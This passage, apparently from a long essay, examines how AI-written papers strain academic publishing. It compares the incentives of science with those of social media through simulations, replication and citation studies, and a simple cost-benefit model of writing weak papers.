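Both support a simpler policy, in which editors reject badly written papers without sending them to reviewers or having to mention AI. Munger guesses that full review takes an editor about 20 times as long as immediate rejection. If the first decision takes one unit of time and full review another 20, an editor who receives 100 papers and sends 60 to reviewers spends 1,300 units. If submissions double, the editor spends 2,600 units when sending out the same proportion, but only 1,400 when still sending out 60.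 Gunitsky's journal, *Security Studies*, came to reject 75 per cent of its submissions without review, Hegemon reports.

This is the most practical of the remedies, because it saves reviewers' and editors' time and needs no new rules or software. It depends on editors recognising bad work quickly, an ability Ginsparg says arXiv's moderators are losing. Munger has in mind the prose a chatbot produces when asked for a whole manuscript in one go, which an author can hide with a little more effort. For the special issue he is editing, he allows AI at every stage as long as the authors check the results and the writing is good.

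The harm falls on people whose research is better than their English. They gained the most from language models as writing aids, and a hurried editor may mistake their prose for a machine's and return the paper without comments. A quick rejection at least lets them try another journal the same week. If arXiv rejects a paper, its author has fewer alternatives and has used half of the month's submission allowance.

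## How the rewards of science differ from those of social media

arXiv's limit and the journals' quick rejections act on papers that people have already written. They leave alone the reasons for writing so many. Those reasons came up in March 2026, when the political scientist Alexander Kustov published an online essay called "Academics Need to Wake Up on AI". He argued that much of academia was in denial about how good Claude Code had become at producing journal articles, the 6,000 to 8,000 words that most social scientists need in quantity to get a job. The essay drew more than a million views, and Kustov disclosed that AI had written it.

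Dave Karpf, a professor of political communication, replied that Kustov was partly right. He thinks the journal article is probably finished as the main unit of academic work, and he is glad. Young scholars learn to write barely publishable papers and send them from journal to journal until they draw lenient reviewers. Hiring and tenure committees cannot read everything published in other specialities, so they count articles and look at which journals took them. Karpf writes that articles are "how we keep score", and that the score was never the purpose. He thinks anyone who believes Claude Code is a better social scientist than they are is probably right, because at some point they stopped trying to answer questions and started trying to publish as many articles as possible.

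Karpf does not want to ban the tools. In 2007 he built a ranking of American political blogs, first counting by hand and then using software his father wrote. Every month the two of them went through the odd results together. Today he would have an AI agent write the software but would still check the odd results himself. He also considers AI a smaller crisis than the long decline in university funding and the political attacks on universities, which make jobs scarcer and competition to publish harder.

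The argument took place on social media, which rewards attention. Karpf's first response was a snarky post on Bluesky. Kustov's million views show that his claim interested or annoyed a lot of people, but it could have done so just as well if it were false, and nobody had to use it in their own work. If scientists were rewarded the same way, easily produced papers would fill journals as easily produced posts have filled feeds.

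### What each system rewards

| | Science | Social media |
|---|---|---|
| What earns a reward | A new result that gets through review, preferably before anyone else's | A post that people like, share or argue with |
| Who gives it | Editors, reviewers, colleagues who cite the work, hiring and tenure committees | Other users, helped by software that chooses what they see |
| How fast | Months or years | Minutes or days |
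| What a false item costs its maker | A career, if colleagues prove fraud; often very little for an honest mistake | Usually nothing |
| Whether later users must rely on it | Yes, if they build on the result; no, if they only cite it | Rarely |

On social media, a copied joke can earn as many likes as the original, but scientists give credit to whoever was first and treat copying as an offence. Dasgupta and David (1985), in *Information Disclosure and the Economics of Science and Technology*, contrast scientists, whose community exists to add to public knowledge, with developers of technology, who want private income from what they discover. An inventor may gain by keeping a method secret, but a scientist cannot get credit for a secret. The priority rule therefore gives scientists an incentive to disclose their findings (Barba Navaretti, Dasgupta and colleagues, 1996).

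David, in *The Economic Logic of “Open Science”*, adds that disclosure lets other people discard unreliable findings. But scientists get little reward for repeating a study to check it, because priority goes to whoever reported the result first.

Social media have no equivalent of priority, but their rewards do change behaviour. In *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues trained software on 26,000 tweets to recognise moral outrage, which they defined as anger or disgust at a perceived wrong together with blame or a wish to punish. They then examined 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 people. When an outraged tweet got ten likes or shares instead of the user's usual five, the user would express 2 to 3 per cent more outrage on their next day of tweeting. Long-standing users reacted less, perhaps because they had already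 learned what their followers liked. In two experiments with 240 people on a simulated Twitter, approval also encouraged outrage.

That is a small change, but the reward comes every day, and it does not depend on whether the accusation is true. Farrell's account of genres suggests that researchers can learn from journals in much the same way, though they get feedback only a few times a year.

### Reuse and reputation

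Junk should still be less rewarding in science than on social media, partly because scientists build on each other's results, which people rarely do with viral posts. If a laboratory reports that a compound blocks a protein, and another laboratory spends a year developing a drug from it, the second laboratory will find out if the report was wrong. It will then stop trusting the first laboratory and warn colleagues.

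Scientists also have long careers in small communities. Someone who wastes a year on a bad result may later review the grant application of the person who published it. A social-media account can be anonymous, and its owner can drop it and start another. Munger notes that academics with tenure keep their jobs if a study finds nothing but lose their jobs if they commit fraud, which is close to the opposite of what social media rewards. He also compares these academics with YouTube creators, who often end up controlled by their audiences because they have no other income. A professor with a secure salary can talk to the public without needing to please it.

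These protections cover some research much better than others. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that software companies fix their bugs because customers notice and leave, whereas scientists have few incentives to correct a flawed result, so errors can last for years. Reusing a result tests it when the later work would fail if the result were wrong, as with a laboratory method, a piece of code or a mathematical lemma. A finding that one wording of a survey question raises support for a policy by three points usually isn't tested this way, because later authors can cite it in their introductions, run their own experiments and never discover that it was false.

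Concern for reputation is a weaker safeguard when papers are checked years after publication. Karpf notes that a new professor in the United States has about six years to earn tenure. The SCORE programme reported in 2026 on papers from 2009 to 2018, long after most of the decisions those papers influenced. Researchers who fail to get a permanent job leave the field, so their reputation in it ten years later matters little to them.

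### How careless methods can spread

Social-media users who chase likes are responding to a reward, but *The Natural Selection of Bad Science* (Smaldino and McElreath, 2016) shows that science could get worse even if no scientist responded to rewards. Successful laboratories train more students, who start their own laboratories and work as they were taught. If laboratories succeed by publishing a lot, whatever habits produce many papers will spread by a process like natural selection.

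Their simulation has 100 laboratories, all honest. Each has a level of effort *e*, from 1 to 100, which represents how rigorous its methods are. In each round a laboratory starts a study with probability

*h* = 1 − 0.2 × log₁₀ *e*

so rigorous laboratories do fewer studies. Ten per cent of new hypotheses are true. A laboratory detects a true one with probability *W*, its power, and mistakes a false one for true with probability

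α = *W* / (1 + (1 − *W*) × *e*)

Journals publish every positive result about a new hypothesis and no negative ones. With *W* fixed at 0.8, the formulas give these results for 1,000 rounds without replication.

| Effort | Studies | False-positive rate | True findings published | False findings published | Share of papers that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 625 | 5% | 50 | 28 | 36% |
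| 15 | 765 | 20% | 61 | 138 | 69% |
| 1 | 1,000 | 67% | 80 | 600 | 88% |

In the simulation, the most careless laboratory publishes almost nine times as many papers as the careful one. It even publishes more true findings, but readers can't tell which ones are true. Each round, the oldest of ten randomly chosen laboratories closes, and the most rewarded of another random ten founds a new one. Effort starts at 75 and falls to its minimum.

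Smaldino and McElreath then added replication, on terms far more favourable than those in real science. Journals published every replication, and each was worth half as much as a new finding. A laboratory whose finding failed to replicate lost 100 times what the finding had earned. When laboratories could choose how much to replicate, replication rose to only about 8 per cent of studies. When the researchers fixed it at half of all studies, effort fell more slowly but still reached its lowest level.

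A penalty for failed replications hurts the average careless laboratory, but a few avoid it. Suppose, in an invented example, that five careful laboratories each score 20 points. Five careless ones each have a 30 per cent chance of avoiding a failed replication and scoring 50, and a 70 per cent chance of scoring −50. The careful laboratories average 20 and the careless ones −20. But the chance that at least one careless laboratory avoids a failed replication is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83 per cent. It then has the highest score of the ten, and its students found the next laboratory. A field where a few stars get most of the jobs and money works somewhat like this.

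The model leaves out much that could help keep standards up. In it, a failed replication never closes a laboratory, however disastrous, and committees look only at the total of rewards and penalties. Smaldino and McElreath acknowledge that the importance of a topic, the quality of the work and the esteem of colleagues also matter, and may be enough to maintain standards in some fields. Their evidence from real research is suggestive. In 44 reviews of published studies from 1960 to 2011, the average chance of detecting a small effect was 24 per cent, and it did not improve over those five decades, although statisticians complained about it throughout. Most of the reforms that followed the replication crisis came after this period.

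In Heesen's model, a tool that cuts only the time spent on checking leads an ambitious scientist to check more. In Smaldino and McElreath's, it would hardly matter. Even if rigour took no time at all, the careful laboratory would run 1,000 studies instead of 625 and publish 125 papers, while the careless one would still publish 680. The results differ because journals in Heesen's simplest case reject wrong papers, so scientists benefit from being careful, while journals in Smaldino and McElreath's model accept them.

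AI might still help with replication. Smaldino and McElreath thought replication would work if other people repeated every study several times, which they called implausible. Agents have made it plausible to rerun every study's analysis several times on the original data, as Xu and Yang's workflow shows, but not to collect new data each time.

### What happens to papers that fail

*Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones* (Serra-Garcia and Gneezy, 2021) examined 80 papers from *Nature*, *Science* and leading journals in economics and psychology that three large projects had retested. By the end of 2019, the papers that failed to replicate had on average 153 more citations than those that held up, or about 16 more a year. The difference is large, since the average paper in the psychology journals got three to six citations a year and the average *Nature* paper got 44.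 If reuse and reputation worked well, papers that failed to replicate would be less influential than those that held up, at least after the failure became known.

The gap did not shrink after the replication projects published their results. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy read a sample of later papers that cited the studies that had failed to replicate, and only 12 per cent of the citations mentioned the failure.

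Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suspect that reviewers apply lower standards to a paper when its results are more interesting. Experts who bet on which studies would replicate were good at predicting the outcomes, and the papers they doubted had more citations. So people in the field could often tell that a result was shaky, and journals had published it anyway. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy stress that they cannot show why reviewers accepted any particular paper. But if they are right, exciting claims do better than sound ones even in good journals, for much the same reasons as on social media.

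More encouragingly, Clark, Connor and Isch (2023) found in *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology* that 228 psychology papers were, on average, cited less after failing to replicate than their earlier trends predicted. Citations fell by 14 per cent on average, from about 24 a year to 21, and the loss grew with time. Earlier studies of fewer such papers had given mixed results. Researchers did not choose at random which papers to retest, so the fall could have other causes, such as growing doubt about a whole line of research.

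These findings are compatible. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy compared the citations of papers that failed to replicate with those of papers that held up, while Clark and colleagues compared the citations of failed papers with the same papers' earlier citations. A famous paper that fails can lose some citations and still be cited more than one that held up. Psychologists do seem to notice failures, unlike most social-media users. But losing three citations a year is a mild penalty for a researcher who was hired long before.

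Formal retraction harms a scientist more than a failed replication does. Retracted papers lose many of their citations, and Smaldino and McElreath mention research showing that a retraction can also substantially reduce citations to the author's earlier work. Colleagues evidently do punish bad work when a journal clearly announces it. A failed replication is easier to miss, and the original authors often dispute it.

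### Competing for attention

Scientists also earn social-media rewards directly. Munger complains that a bad study that goes viral still helps its author get tenure. In that case the researcher gets both kinds of reward for the same study, and the university is rewarding the attention.

In *All Models Are Wrong, But Some Are Trending*, Mike Burnham, a political scientist at Texas A&M University, expects researchers to have to compete more openly for attention. He argues that research used to pass through filters of cost and credibility, which helped readers judge what deserved their time. Somebody had probably agreed to fund a project with its own software and a large new dataset, and a paper with thorough robustness checks had probably come from a careful team with well-informed colleagues. If agents can build the software, run the checks and criticise the draft for anyone, more papers will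 look competent, and researchers will find it harder to stand out by being rigorous.

He lists the obvious dangers, including clickbait research, publication bias and more power for people with contacts in journals and the media. But he spends most of the essay on possible benefits. A profession that had to interest the public might explain itself better. Few people outside universities know what social scientists do, which he suspects makes it a little easier to cut their funding. In April 2026 the US National Science Foundation announced that it would dissolve its directorate for the social, behavioural and economic sciences.

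His best example is Voteview, a regularly updated website that places members of the US Congress on an ideological scale. Journalists and scholars use it constantly, and anyone can check how well its scores predict new votes. But most papers get no further work from their authors once a journal has accepted them. "Publication is a funeral," as Burnham puts it. The makers of a site like Voteview are rewarded both for attention, as on social media, and for reuse, which protects science because users have a reason to notice errors. However, universities give little credit for such sites, and until recently few social scientists could build one.

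Burnham also proposes open repositories where an AI system would check each paper's documentation, try to reproduce its results and publish a report. He compares this with AI research, where researchers share ideas through preprints and public benchmarks without waiting for journals. He concedes that this approach succeeds there partly because the engineering either works or doesn't, and that the field's prestigious outlets have in some ways become more important. That fits Gunitsky's prediction about the prestige of journals. An AI report on every paper would also have the weaknesses of other AI reviewers.

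He wants new hiring standards that give credit for datasets, software and replication packages. He acknowledges that committees might simply count clicks as they now count articles. His forecast also assumes that AI stays near human ability, an assumption he makes for convenience and does not defend.

A more radical suggestion is to take the reporting of results away from people with careers at stake. The blogger sphelps, in *Science Has a Slop Problem. AI Didn't Start It*, agrees with Karpf that pressure to publish was filling journals with poor work long before chatbots. He argues that an AI system "has no career", so it won't withhold a negative result to get into a better journal. He has built a prototype journal in which researchers register their plans in advance, Claude writes up the results against the plan, and people review the papers.

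Registration in advance is a good idea whoever writes the paper. The rest of his argument underrates how easily a user's aims can shape a model's output. In the immigration experiment, the confirmatory prompt changed Claude Code's verdicts even though the model had no career to protect. His journal deals with this by fixing the instructions and publishing them. He also proposes an "r-index" for reviewers, who would score *r* if they had reviewed *r* papers that each got at least *r* citations. He admits that reviewers would get no credit for rejecting a flawed paper. If Serra-Garcia and Gneezy are right about citations, the index would also reward reviewers for approving exciting papers that later fail to replicate.

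### When a weak paper pays

A small calculation shows when writing a weak paper is worthwhile for its author. Let *p* be the chance that it earns a reward, *R* the value of the reward, *c* the cost of writing, *d* the chance that somebody detects the weakness and *F* the penalty. With everything measured in hours of the author's time, the expected gain is

*p* × *R* − *c* − *d* × *F*

If a weak paper has a 10 per cent chance of earning a reward worth 100 hours, its expected reward is 10 hours. With no penalty, writing the paper is worthwhile only if it takes less than 10 hours.

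| | Expected reward | Cost of writing | Expected penalty | Gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 10 | 200 | 0 | −190 |
| Written with an agent | 10 | 5 | 0 | +5 |
| Written with an agent, with a 50% chance of a penalty worth 20 hours | 10 | 5 | 10 | −5 |

When a paper took 200 hours to write, the work itself deterred people from writing weak ones, so no penalty was needed. At five hours each, an author can write forty papers in the same time and expect four to succeed, for a reward worth 400 hours. Social media work the same way. A post takes a minute, an occasional success is worth far more than that, and a bad post carries no penalty, so people keep posting. Without penalties, a journal system that accepts some weak papers creates the same incentive, whatever its traditions.

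The penalty in the last row restores the old result only if detection is good enough. If the penalty is 20 hours, the author needs to face more than a 25 per cent chance of being caught. At 21 per cent, the share of invented references that arXiv's moderators seem to have stopped, the author still gains a little under an hour. A harsher penalty can make up for poor detection. arXiv's one-year ban would be a much larger penalty than 20 hours for a working scientist, but almost no penalty for a paper mill with a supply of spare names.

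Harsh penalties can also deter good work, because good work sometimes fails. Suppose a careful paper takes 55 hours and has a 60 per cent chance of earning the same reward. On average, its author gains the equivalent of 5 hours. If checkers wrongly condemn one sound paper in four and impose the 20-hour penalty, that gain disappears, and the author has no net incentive to write the paper. Smaldino and McElreath warn against punishing failed replications severely, because a true finding can fail to replicate by chance and some of the most important discoveries look unlikely at first. Penalties are safest where the evidence is clearest, as with a reference to a paper that does not exist.

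Detection and penalties can do little about a paper whose only fault is that nobody needed it. Its results can be reproduced and its references are real, so *d* is close to zero, and with an agent its expected reward exceeds the time it takes to write. The only part of the formula left to change is the reward. If a hiring committee read a candidate's three best papers and ignored the rest, an extra weak paper might be worth 30 hours to its author instead of 100. Its expected reward would fall to 3 hours, less than the 5 it takes to write.
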